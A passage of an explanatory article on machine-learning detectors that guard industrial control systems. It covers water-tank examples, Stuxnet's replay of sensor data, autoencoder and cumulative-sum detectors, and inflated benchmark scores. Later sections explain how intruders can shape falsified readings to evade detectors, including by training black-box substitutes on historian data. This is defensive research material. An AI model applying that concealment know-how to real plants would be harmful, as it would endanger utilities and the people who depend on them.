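# Machine Learning That Guards Cyber-Physical Systems and How to Make It Withstand Attack

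## Cyber-physical systems and the learned models that guard them

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process that computers monitor and control over a network. Examples include power grids, water works, self-driving cars and insulin pumps. An industrial CPS is called an industrial control system (ICS), which includes the sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory computers that run a refinery or a treatment plant. A break-in to a CPS can do more harm than one to an office network, because besides stealing or destroying data, the intruder can overfill a tank, black out a district or change a dose of insulin.

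Engineers first defended these systems much as they did other computers, with encryption and access control. These measures keep people out but do little to stop an intruder who is already inside. Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning models, called learned detectors, to monitor the plant's data and raise an alarm when the data look like an attack. These detectors are vulnerable because they rely entirely on that data, some of which the intruder may control.

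### The control loop

An invented water tank will do to show the parts. The tank is 5 metres deep and supplies a small town. A level sensor measures the depth of the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and motors, takes the reading once a minute and applies a fixed rule: pump on below 2 metres, pump off above 4 metres. The pump is the actuator, the device that turns an electrical command into a physical change. While it runs, it adds 2 centimetres of depth a minute, and the town draws off 1 centimetre a minute all day long. The depth *h*, in metres, therefore changes from one minute to the next as

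$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.02\,u_t - 0.01$$

where *u* is 1 when the pump runs and 0 when it does not. The level climbs from 2 to 4 metres in 200 minutes, sinks back in another 200, and starts again.

The PLC also sends its readings to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects data from all the PLCs and shows it to the operators. A database called the historian stores this data, which can be used to train a learned detector.

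The PLC acts on the reported water level, which can differ from the real one. If someone freezes the reading at 3 metres while the tank is filling, the PLC never switches the pump off. The real level passes 4 metres after 100 minutes and reaches the rim after 200, while the SCADA screen still shows 3 metres. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite error, produced on a small working treatment plant in Singapore. The researchers made a tank appear fuller than it was, so the PLC ran a pump that drew water from it while the real level fell below the low mark. According to the paper, the tank would have run dry given enough time, damaging the pumps.

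The best-known attack of this type, Stuxnet, involved no machine learning on either side. This malicious code, which came to light in 2010, targeted the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013) analyzed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two attack routines, one that raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges and one that changed the speed of their rotors. In the pressure routine, the malicious code placed itself between the plant's own control program and the electrical signals. It recorded 21 seconds of genuine sensor values and replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The control program kept running, but it received this loop as input, as did the operators' screens and any alarm software behind them.

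It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the troubles at Natanz that inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. He argues more firmly that although the target was unique, the tactics were generic, and other attackers can apply them to other plants.

A defender can detect a loop of old data because real sensor noise does not repeat exactly, and because replayed readings soon stop matching what the pumps and valves are doing. In the toy tank, the equation predicts that a level of 3.00 metres will rise to 3.01 after the pump runs for a minute, so a reading that stays at 3.00 contradicts it. Engineers call the difference between the reported value and the expected one the residual, and much of attack detection consists of monitoring it.

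### Four jobs for a learned model

The equation is enough for one tank, but a plant with dozens of interlinked sensors seldom has one that accurate. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, survey the field and explain why researchers turned to machine learning for detection. The Kalman filter, the classical tool that combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements, loses accuracy in complex plants and performs poorly against stealthy attacks. Simple statistical control charts handle many different sensors poorly. A neural network can learn the relations between sensors from the historian's records. Because it monitors the physical process, it can still detect an intruder who has evaded every check on the network.

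Anyone who can work out what the model accepts as normal can shape false data to stay within those limits. The survey gives an example from electricity metering, where researchers built an attack on models that utilities could use to detect energy theft. The falsified readings showed low consumption, and the models did not flag them.

A second job is **estimating the true state** of the plant from readings that are noisy, late or partly wrong. A model for the tank might learn to give 90% of the weight to the level sensor and 10% to a calculation from the pump's running time, because the sensor was more accurate in training data collected when nobody was falsifying its readings. That weighting also makes the model easy to mislead. If an attacker later lowers the sensor's reading by a metre, the estimate drops by 90 centimetres.

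Models can also **replace a lost sensor**. Olowononi and colleagues describe a system for vehicles built on a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitation data and the other tries to tell it from real data. The system learns the normal exchange between the controller and the physical vehicle, flags departures from it, and predicts the correct state so that the vehicle can recover. However, a replacement reading is only as reliable as the sensors it is computed from. Suppose the tank's level sensor has failed, a model computes the depth from a flow meter on the inlet pipe, and an attacker makes that meter read 10 per cent low. The computed level now rises by 0.8 centimetres a minute instead of 1, so each filling takes 250 minutes and adds 2.5 metres of water. The first filling ends at 4.5 metres and the second at the rim, while the computed level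 stays within its usual range.

The last job is **choosing control actions**. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some researchers have trained such programs to pick the best response to an attack while it is under way. An attacker can make a learned controller take an action of the attacker's choice by feeding it false observations.

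The potential harm from an attack increases along this list. If an attacker fools a detector, it raises no alarm, and the plant is no worse protected than it was without the model, unless the operators have stopped checking for themselves. Fooling an estimator or controller lets the attacker influence physical equipment, such as a pump, through the model's output.

### The claim that the guard needs guarding

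Olowononi and colleagues argue that the models which secure a CPS "must themselves be resilient". No access control keeps every intruder out, so a CPS has to keep working while it is under attack, and machine learning is one of the main ways to achieve this. But machine-learning models give wrong answers when someone manipulates their data, and an intruder in a CPS is well placed to do so.

Much of the evidence for the third step comes from outside cyber-physical systems. Most of the attacks that the survey describes in detail fool image classifiers or programs that play video games, and far fewer concern pumps or power lines. Five years later, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, reviewed 101 studies and still found that research on the risks of AI concentrates on ordinary computer systems and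 misses the conditions of industrial ones. They included only open-access papers in English, so their review leaves out part of the field. They nevertheless accept the claim, and treat AI in a plant as both a defence and an additional attack surface.

The claim is right as a research agenda, but "must" is too strong as a condition for using a model at all. A detector that a skilled attacker can evade may still catch a clumsy one, and it forces the skilled attacker to do more work. The main danger is that operators will take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

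### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion means altering the data that a trained model receives so that the model gives the wrong answer. In a CPS, this is usually a concealment attack, in which false sensor data keep an ongoing physical anomaly from raising an alarm. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data that engineers use to train or retrain the model. If the tank's detector were retrained every month, an attacker could raise the recorded levels slightly each time until the detector classified 4.8 metres as normal. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model repeatedly and builds a copy from its answers.

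*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists model extraction as a privacy breach. That fits a company whose model is a trade secret. A water utility has more reason to worry about evasion, because an attacker with a copy of its model can test evasions offline until one works.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as his actions. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. Olowononi and colleagues regard the black-box case as the realistic one. But hiding these details protects the model less than one might expect, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the original. The survey reports that this method has worked against several types of model,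 but that later critics found it often needs larger changes to the data and succeeds less often.

Most of this research goes back to work on images. Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, but their way of finding the changes was slow. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast one, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

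Here *x* is the input, *y* the correct answer and *θ* the model's parameters. *J* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of *J* with respect to *x* gives the direction in which to change each component of the input slightly to increase the loss. The formula uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every component of the input changes by the same small amount *ε*. The attacker then submits *x* + *η* in place of *x*.

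Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a detector's alarm score is a weighted sum of 50 readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving one reading by 0.05 changes the score by only 0.005, but moving all 50 by 0.05, each in the unfavourable direction, changes it by 0.25. Changes too small to notice individually can therefore add up to a significant change in the score, and the total grows with the number of inputs.

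The method now serves more as a baseline than as a serious test. It takes a single step, while stronger attacks repeat the step many times or search for the smallest change that works. It also needs the gradient, which a white-box attacker has but a black-box attacker must approximate. It was designed for images, in which an attacker can alter any pixel freely. It doesn't account for which sensors an intruder can reach or whether the altered readings still obey the physics of a tank.

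A model's robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers when somebody manipulates its inputs or training data. Resilience is the whole system's ability to keep running safely, and to recover, while under attack. The survey's "resilient machine learning" is mostly what other researchers call robustness. Either can exist without the other. A mechanical float switch that cuts the pump's power at 4.8 metres makes the toy tank more resilient even if its detector is easy to fool, and a very robust detector does not protect the tank if nobody answers the alarm at night.

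### Open directions and shared data

Olowononi and colleagues end with four research directions, which are at very different stages. The first refines adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. Manipulating every example by the same amount takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse on clean data. Adaptive adversarial training sets the amount separately for each example. In the one experiment the survey cites, the model lost a little robustness but still performed well on clean data.

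The second direction is context awareness, in which a system gathers information about its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to them. The survey's only example concerns radio links between vehicles rather than attack detection. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a more relevant one, in which a large outflow from a tank may be normal by day but suspicious in the middle of the night, when people use little water. A third direction is federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

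The fourth, telling attacks from faults, may be the most pressing for a plant, and the survey cites no solution to it. A level sensor stuck at 3 metres because of dirt sends the same data as one that an intruder has frozen at 3 metres. The dirty sensor needs a technician to clean it, while the intrusion calls for cutting network connections and perhaps running the plant by hand.

Progress on any of these requires data from plants under attack, which real utilities rarely release. Three public datasets on water systems fill much of the gap.

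The SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) dataset comes from the six-stage plant in Singapore, where Goh and colleagues recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second for eleven days, with seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Their paper lists 36 attacks, but the SUTD university page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41, so studies that report the share of attacks they detected may be using different totals.

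WADI (Water Distribution) is the companion testbed. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes data from 123 sensors and actuators, covering fourteen normal days and two days with 15 attacks. In 2019 the university removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable, so results from before and after that date are hard to compare.

BATADAL, the competition that Taormina and colleagues ran in 2017, simulated a medium-sized town network with seven tanks and nine PLCs. The organisers gave seven teams hourly values of 43 variables, with one year of data free of attacks and a second set containing seven attacks. They then ranked the teams on seven more attacks. In some of the attacks, they also falsified the data sent to SCADA to hide the physical effects.

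The organisers of BATADAL fixed their attacks before seeing the teams' algorithms, and the attacks in the two testbeds likewise targeted the water process. A high score on any of the three therefore shows that a detector is good at finding intruders who are not trying to fool that particular detector.

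## How a learned detector recognises an attack on a physical process

In the toy tank, one equation gives the expected level, and readings that keep departing from it are suspect. A learned detector works the same way, but it learns its expectations from recorded data. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages. The detector first prepares the raw readings, for example by cutting them into short stretches of time. A trained model then processes the prepared data, and a final step turns the model's output into a verdict, usually by comparing an anomaly score with a threshold. Detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score, which also determines what data an engineer must collect before training one.

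### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Designers usually make one of its inner layers narrower than the input so that the network can't simply copy each number. Suppose the tank's sensors report three values every minute: whether the pump is running, the flow in the inlet pipe and the change in level. In normal operation the first value determines the other two, so the network can compress all three into a single number and still restore them. It can't do this for a combination that breaks the pattern, such as a running pump and a level that does not rise. The restored values then differ from the reported ones, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score.

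Engineers train the network on normal data alone. This is its main practical attraction, because they can hardly collect examples of attacks without risking damage to the plant. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe an open-source design of this kind. During training, the software adjusts the network's parameters to make the reconstruction error as small as possible on average. The error at any moment is

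$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

where *s* is the reported value of sensor *i*, *o* is the network's reconstruction of it and *n* is the number of sensors. This is the mean squared error. To set the threshold, the designers computed the error for every moment of the training data and took the 99.5th percentile, the value that only 0.5% of those moments exceed. In operation, the detector reports an attack whenever the error is above the threshold. Without further processing, it would therefore flag one moment in 200 of its own attack-free training data.

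Suppose three sensors have readings scaled from 0 to 1, and the network is off by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or 0.127. If the network is usually off by 0.1 on every sensor, the normal mean squared error is 0.01, and a threshold of 0.02 easily catches this case.

In a plant with 82 sensors, the number that Erba and colleagues used from the WADI testbed, the same 0.6 miss contributes only 0.36 / 82, or 0.0044. With the usual miss on the other 81 sensors, the total is 0.014, which is below the threshold. The detector would not raise an alarm until that one sensor was off by more than 0.91. A real threshold would be tighter in the larger plant, because averaging also steadies the normal error. But if the sensors' errors are independent, the normal fluctuation shrinks only as 1/√*n*, while a single bad sensor's contribution shrinks as 1/*n*. The detector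 can often still catch a physical attack because such an attack seldom disturbs just one reading. An overflowing tank, for example, also changes nearby flows and pressures.

The last component is a time window. The detector compares the average of the most recent errors with the threshold, which suppresses brief alarms. With a threshold of 0.02 and a window of three readings, errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 average 0.017 and raise no alarm, while errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 average 0.023 and raise one. The window also delays detection, since an attack has to last long enough to lift the average above the threshold. Erba and colleagues used a window of 60 seconds for WADI and 45 minutes for BATADAL, where readings came every 15 minutes.

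Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that when such detectors raise an alarm, they do not identify the sensor or actuator that an attacker manipulated. An operator could look for the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, but the network computes each reconstruction from many inputs, so one false level reading can also increase the error for a flow meter that the attacker did not manipulate.

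### Clean scores and false alarms

Erba and colleagues trained this detector on normal data from both water systems and tested it on attacks that were not hidden by falsified readings. It reached a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.90 on BATADAL, and a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.77 on WADI. Falsifying readings to hide the attacks lowers these scores much further. The BATADAL figures are not comparable with those of the original competition, because the team re-created the attacks without the organisers' concealment and sampled the data more often.

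Both scores count individual readings rather than whole attacks. A recall of 0.60 means the detector flagged 60% of the readings taken during attacks, but it may still have raised an alarm during every attack. F1, a common way to combine the two scores, is twice their product divided by their sum, and it comes to 0.72 on both datasets. The team seems to have picked each window because it separated attacks from false alarms well. A utility with no recorded attacks could not tune its detector that way, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than it would get.

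They also report an accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, of 0.97 on WADI. That figure is nearly worthless because the other scores imply that roughly one reading in twenty belonged to an attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 0.95.

The false-positive rate, the share of normal readings that the detector flags, was 0.01 on both datasets. At one reading a second, that means about 864 false flags a day. At one reading every 15 minutes, it means about one a day.

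The 864 seconds tend to cluster into longer alarms. A plant changes slowly, so an unusual but harmless state, such as a tank refilling after maintenance, lasts for minutes and keeps the error high throughout. The time window adds to this effect. With a 60-second window, one very large error stays in the average for a full minute and can keep the alarm on for all of it. The daily total could therefore be about fourteen one-minute alarms or a single alarm of about a quarter of an hour. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, although the difference matters a great deal to operators.

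Precision would also fall in a real plant, because attacks there are much rarer than in a test set. Suppose a utility suffers one attack a year, lasting an hour, and its detector flags 68% of that hour. Over the year, the detector would flag 2,448 seconds correctly and about 315,000 falsely. Its precision, 0.77 on the test data, would fall below 0.01.

### Prediction and the cumulative sum

An autoencoder receives the reading it has to reproduce, so it may copy a slightly false value along with the true ones. A prediction model avoids this by forecasting the next reading from past readings only. The detector then compares the forecast with the sensor's reading. The model may be the tank's equation or a neural network trained on normal records. Sudden changes are harder to forecast, because the model cannot predict that an operator is about to open a valve.

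Kravchik and Shabtai trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the data, to do this without any labelled attacks. It detected 31 of the 36 attacks in SWaT, according to *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019). This score counts whole attacks, so it is not comparable with the autoencoder's recall of 0.68.

Many prediction-based detectors don't compare each residual with a threshold but add the residuals up. The cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used for quality control, starts from a sum of zero and updates it at every reading:

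$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b\big)$$

Here *r* is the residual and *b* is an allowance set slightly above the residual's usual size. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, then resets *S* to zero. In normal operation most residuals are smaller than *b*, so *S* keeps falling back towards zero. If residuals stay even slightly above *b*, *S* grows.

In the toy tank, let the usual residual be 0.3 centimetres, *b* 0.5 and *τ* 3. An intruder freezes the level reading while the pump is running, which makes every residual 1 centimetre, so the sum grows by 0.5 a minute and passes 3 in the seventh minute. A harmless glitch that makes one reading 1.5 centimetres too high produces two large residuals, one on the way up and one on the way back. Together they add 2 centimetres to the sum, which then falls by 0.2 centimetres in each ordinary minute. A simple threshold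 on each residual would have to be at least 1.5 centimetres to ignore the glitch, so it would miss the frozen sensor.

Engineers can set *b* and *τ* using only normal data and a decision about how many false alarms they will accept. The choice also limits what the test can detect, because a falsified signal whose residuals stay below *b* never increases the sum.

### Classifiers, physical rules and network monitors

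A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks. Common types are the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes. Their reported detection rates often exceed 99%. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that labelled attack data are scarce, so many researchers use models that do not need them. Besides autoencoders, these include clustering methods, which group similar readings and flag those far from every group.

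Rules derived from physics need no attack data either, and sometimes no training. The toy tank could have a rule that if the pump has run for five minutes, the level must have risen by 4 to 6 centimetres. An operator can read such a rule and check an alarm against it. But someone has to write the rules, and the work grows quickly with the size of the plant. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection techniques, considers one detector built on physical equations intractable for a plant the size of WADI. Researchers can reduce the work by fitting the equations to recorded data or having a program search the records for relations that always hold. The rules then share a weakness with learned models, because a relation that held for two weeks by coincidence becomes a rule and causes a false alarm when it first fails.

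What a detector checks matters more than how it is built. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish three properties a detector can check. Spatial consistency means that the sensors agree with one another, as when the inlet flow matches the rise in level. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the ones before it. Statistical properties include a signal's mean and spread and each sensor's characteristic noise. This noise can serve as a fingerprint, but sensors drift as they age, and the fingerprint then causes false alarms.

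Some published detectors check only part of this. PASAD, a method by Aoudi and colleagues, learns the regular rhythm of a signal from normal data and measures how far new readings stray from it. Because it treats each sensor separately, it can detect that a level reading departs from its usual pattern, but not that it contradicts the flow meter next to it. An autoencoder that processes readings from one moment at a time can detect the contradiction, but not a plausible set of readings that comes at the wrong time.

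Other detectors monitor the network instead of the physical process. Industrial traffic suits them because machines produce it on a schedule. A controller may read a sensor at fixed intervals for years. A detector learns this pattern from recordings of normal traffic, and a supervised one also needs recordings of attacks. However, Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, an account of research at RWTH Aachen University, reports that irregular delays on wireless links set off detectors that rely on timing.

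In a car, the corresponding network is the CAN (controller area network) bus, a shared line over which the brakes, engine and other units exchange short messages. Each message carries an identifier for its content, but the basic protocol does not verify the sender. Many messages repeat at a fixed interval. If a detector has learned from ordinary driving that a wheel-speed message appears every 10 milliseconds, it will flag extra copies that appear in between, but not a false speed sent on schedule by the usual unit. Detecting the false speed requires a model of the content, such as one that compares the four wheels with each other and with the engine. The training drives must also cover enough weather, roads and driving styles, or the detector may mistake normal driving in unfamiliar conditions, such as ice, for an attack.

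### When the test contains the same attacks as the training data

The high scores of supervised classifiers usually come from randomly splitting one dataset, with 80% of the records used for training and 20% for testing, so both parts contain the same attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested whether classifiers detect attacks that were absent from their training data. They used 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline system with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belong to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories. They removed one type or category at a time from the training data of three published classifiers (a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network) and measured how much of the removed attacks each classifier still detected.

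When a category of attack was left out of training, recall fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some attacks. The neural network's detection of packets that sent malicious state commands to the equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. However, the random forest and the neural network still recognised almost every packet with a malicious function code (the part of a command that tells a device what to do) without having trained on any. Precision hardly changed in any of the tests, so a team that monitored only precision would have missed the drop in recall.

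Three attack types that reported random pressure values show what the classifiers had learned. Two of them sent values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or a 32-digit number. The classifiers caught these without training on them, but a simple rule with an upper and a lower limit would have done just as well. The third type sent mostly believable pressures, and all three classifiers had much lower recall on it.

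Kus and colleagues conclude that these classifiers behave much like signature-based detectors, which recognise only attacks already on their list. The evidence is strong for the three models and one small pipeline, but weaker beyond them. Kus and colleagues wanted to include four more recent detectors, but they could not obtain the code, and attempts to rebuild the detectors failed to reproduce the published results. Their finding also does not apply directly to autoencoders, which never train on attacks and so cannot memorise them. Training only on normal data has its own drawbacks, however. Kus and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained this way detected fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

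### Point adjustment

A different flaw affects the scores of detectors trained on normal data. Under point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, a single flagged reading anywhere in an attack counts as if the detector had flagged every reading in it. The rule is sensible in that one alarm may be enough to send an operator to look, but it can greatly inflate scores. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, with no change to the detector.

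The adjustment even gives random guessing a high score. A program might ignore the data and flag one second in a hundred at random. If attacks take up 5% of the test data and last ten minutes each, the program flags about six seconds of each attack, so its recall is 0.01, its precision 0.05 and its F1 about 0.02. The chance that it misses all 600 seconds of an attack is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2%, so its recall after adjustment is 0.998. Its precision rises to 0.84, because each detected attack now counts as 600 correct flags while each false alarm still counts as one. Its F1 rises to 0.91.

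*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that this happens on real benchmarks, including SWaT and WADI. It recommends comparing every new detector with random scores and with an untrained network. The table lists its result for random scores on WADI next to the F1 of several detectors. Two of these, from 2026, use a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant that runs alongside it. Another, *ASTRO* (2026), combines a neural network that models the links between sensors with a program that learns where to set the threshold.

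| Detector | Source | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual digital twin | *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) | 0.58 |
| Information-theoretic digital twin | *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) | 0.62 |
| Autoencoder | Erba and colleagues | 0.72 |
| ASTRO | *ASTRO* | 0.79 |
| Two best detectors in a review | *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* | above 0.97 |
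| Random scores, point-adjusted | *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* | about 0.97 |

These scores do not rank the detectors, because the studies prepared and scored the data differently. An F1 of 0.97 on WADI cannot be interpreted without knowing the scoring method. The lower scores are easier to believe because WADI is hard. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* reports an F1 of 0.83 on SWaT and attributes its lower score on WADI partly to three attacks that altered readings by less than the ordinary noise. The contextual twin's F1 of 0.58 and precision of 0.90 imply a recall of only about 0.43. An operator with few staff might still prefer it to a detector that catches more attacks but raises frequent false alarms.

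Faulty labels also distort the scores. Goh and colleagues note that some of the SWaT attacks did not work as intended. If a study still counts these as attacks, a detector gets a lower score for raising no alarm while the plant ran normally.

### The replacement metrics

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for point adjustment. PA%K credits a whole attack only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. Others score the overlap between alarms and attacks, or average the results over many thresholds so that nobody can choose the one that gives the best score. An alarm in the last minute of an attack is of little use to an operator. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) points out that most metrics still handle detection delay badly.

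*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random guessing can still win under the new metrics. On six benchmarks, none from the water testbeds, a random detector given a single try mostly could not. Even under the weakest metric, it came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the data series.

The guesser does better on some metrics when it may try several times and report the best result. Under affiliation F1, which measures how close alarms lie to the true anomalies, its best score came that close on a quarter of the series after three tries and on nearly all of them after 41. Under metrics based on the ROC curve, which plots detected anomalies against false alarms, it took about ten tries to do so on a quarter of the series. Extra tries barely changed the results under PA%K and the metrics based on precision and recall, except on one of the six benchmarks. Machine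 learning researchers commonly try several versions of a detector and publish the best one, so a score on affiliation F1 or a ROC-based metric is hard to judge unless the paper states how many versions they tried.

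## What an attacker can know and change in a plant

Most published scores for learned detectors come from attacks that were not designed to evade them. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to falsify sensor readings, and his chances depend on which readings he can change and how much he knows about the detector. Researchers took their early assumptions about both from image recognition, and those assumptions fit a plant poorly.

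### A few sensors, changed a lot

A plant's sensors report to different PLCs, which may be kilometres apart, so an intruder who has broken into one pumping station can falsify only that station's readings. The intruder can change those readings a great deal, because the operators never see the true values next to the false ones. Someone who attacks an image classifier faces nearly the opposite limits and can alter every pixel, but only slightly, because a person looking at the image must not notice.

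Two measures of a change's size capture the difference. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single reading, and the L0 measure is the number of readings changed. Suppose a plant has five sensors with readings scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | | |
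| Small change everywhere | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 5 |
| One large change | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A test borrowed from image recognition might allow any change of up to 0.05 in each sensor reading (an L-infinity limit). This limit permits small changes to every sensor but excludes a large change to one. An intruder who controls only sensor 3 can make a large change to that sensor's reading but cannot alter the others.

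How a robustness test measures the size of a change affects how useful the test is. Suppose the alarm score is a weighted sum of the five readings, with weights of 0.2 or −0.2. Changes of up to 0.05 per sensor can move the score by at most 0.05, while the single large change moves it by 0.10. A proof that the detector withstands every change of up to 0.05 per sensor therefore doesn't cover the intruder at sensor 3.

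An L0 limit caps how many sensors the attacker controls but not which ones, and the choice of sensors matters as much as the number. There are about 1.7 million ways to choose 4 of the 82 WADI sensors. Erba and colleagues ran one test with the sensors that suit the attacker best and another with the sensors connected to a single PLC. The single-PLC test is closer to a real break-in, but a designer who can't predict where a break-in will happen also needs to consider the attacker's best case.

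Ghosh and colleagues still use the L-infinity measure, limiting the change to each sensor to a fixed fraction of its range. A 10% limit would let an attacker move a level reading by half a metre in a tank 5 metres deep. They forbid changes to the reported states of pumps and valves, but their attacker can falsify many sensors at once, which an intruder at one station cannot do.

### Evasion as a constrained problem

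Ghosh and colleagues write evasion as a search for the smallest change that flips the detector's decision:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(X+\delta)=0$$

Here *X* is a series of readings taken during an attack, *δ* is the falsification added to it, and *f* is the detector's verdict, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for normal operation. The letter *p* stands for the chosen measure of size. Three further conditions keep the false data believable:

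$$x_t+\delta_t \in P(x_t)$$

$$\lVert \delta_{t+1}-\delta_t \rVert_2 < 2\tau$$

$$\delta_t^{(w)}=\delta_t^{(w')} \ \text{ if windows } w \text{ and } w' \text{ both contain } x_t$$

The condition with *P* requires sensor readings to stay within their valid ranges. A level of 7 metres in a 5-metre tank would fail a simple range check, regardless of the learned model's output.

The condition with *τ* requires **smooth change over time** by limiting how much the falsification can grow from one reading to the next. If *τ* is 1 centimetre in the toy tank, an attacker needs more than 50 minutes to build up to hiding a metre of water. A sudden jump would be physically implausible and could trigger a safety mechanism or prompt an operator to check.

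The last condition is **consistency across overlapping windows**. Many detectors process data in short, overlapping windows. If each window holds four readings and moves forward one reading at a time, the level at minute 10 appears in four windows. A program that altered each window separately might produce four different false values for that minute, but the sensor reports only one.

A falsification can meet all these conditions and still contradict the rest of the plant. When the level reading is frozen at 3 metres while the tank fills, it stays in range, its gap from the true level grows by only 1 centimetre a minute, and the overlapping windows agree. But the pump is running, so the reading should be rising. To rule out such cases, the false readings must also be consistent with the rest of the plant.

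Ghosh and colleagues leave this condition out of the formula because a full physical model would be too complex. One of their attacks approximates it by changing sensor readings together if they were correlated in the data. Correlation can miss even a strict physical law. In the toy tank, the inlet flow is as likely to be high when the level is 2.5 metres as when it is 3.5, so the correlation between flow and level is about zero, although the flow determines exactly how fast the level rises.

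They enforce smoothness by keeping every falsification smaller than *τ*. This prevents jumps of more than 2*τ*, but it also narrows the test by excluding a slow drift to a large error. We can therefore learn little about patient attackers from their benchmark.

For an intruder confined to one station, the problem must also limit access by requiring *δ* to be zero for every sensor he does not control. Erba and colleagues include this limit in their version. They also look for false readings that the detector's network reconstructs with little error, rather than for the smallest change. This is closer to what an intruder wants, since keeping the change small does not in itself help him. The smallest change is more useful to a defender, who can treat it as a safety margin.

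The attacker also has limited time, because each false value must be ready before the next reading is due. The white-box method that Erba and colleagues tested took 0.6 seconds on average for each WADI reading, with a standard deviation of 0.4. WADI's sensors report every second, so the method probably missed the deadline fairly often. A neural network trained in advance took about 5 milliseconds.

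An attacker can also make normal data look like an attack, so that operators stop trusting the alarms. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Cary and Cebul (2020) compare this to the Three Mile Island accident, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for the operators to understand what was happening.

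### What the attacker knows

Following Biggio and colleagues, Erba and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge with four items: the training data, the features (the sensor readings the detector uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For the toy tank, these would be the historian's records, the list of sensors, the fact that the detector is an autoencoder, and its weights and threshold.

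The terms white-box and black-box refer only to what an attacker knows about the algorithm and its parameters. A black-box attacker may still have all the data, which can be enough to evade the detector. A detector trained on normal operation learns how the plant behaves, and an attacker with the same records can learn this too. The black-box attacker in the study knew only that the detector used deep learning. He trained his own network to make abnormal readings look normal, and 16 hours of WADI data were enough to cut detection sharply. Keeping the historian's records secret therefore protects the detector more than keeping its design secret. Cary and Cebul's first recommendation is also to protect the historian.

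Access to the features has two parts, because an intruder may be able to read sensors that he cannot falsify.

| Attacker | Can read | Can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the SCADA system | All sensors | All sensors |
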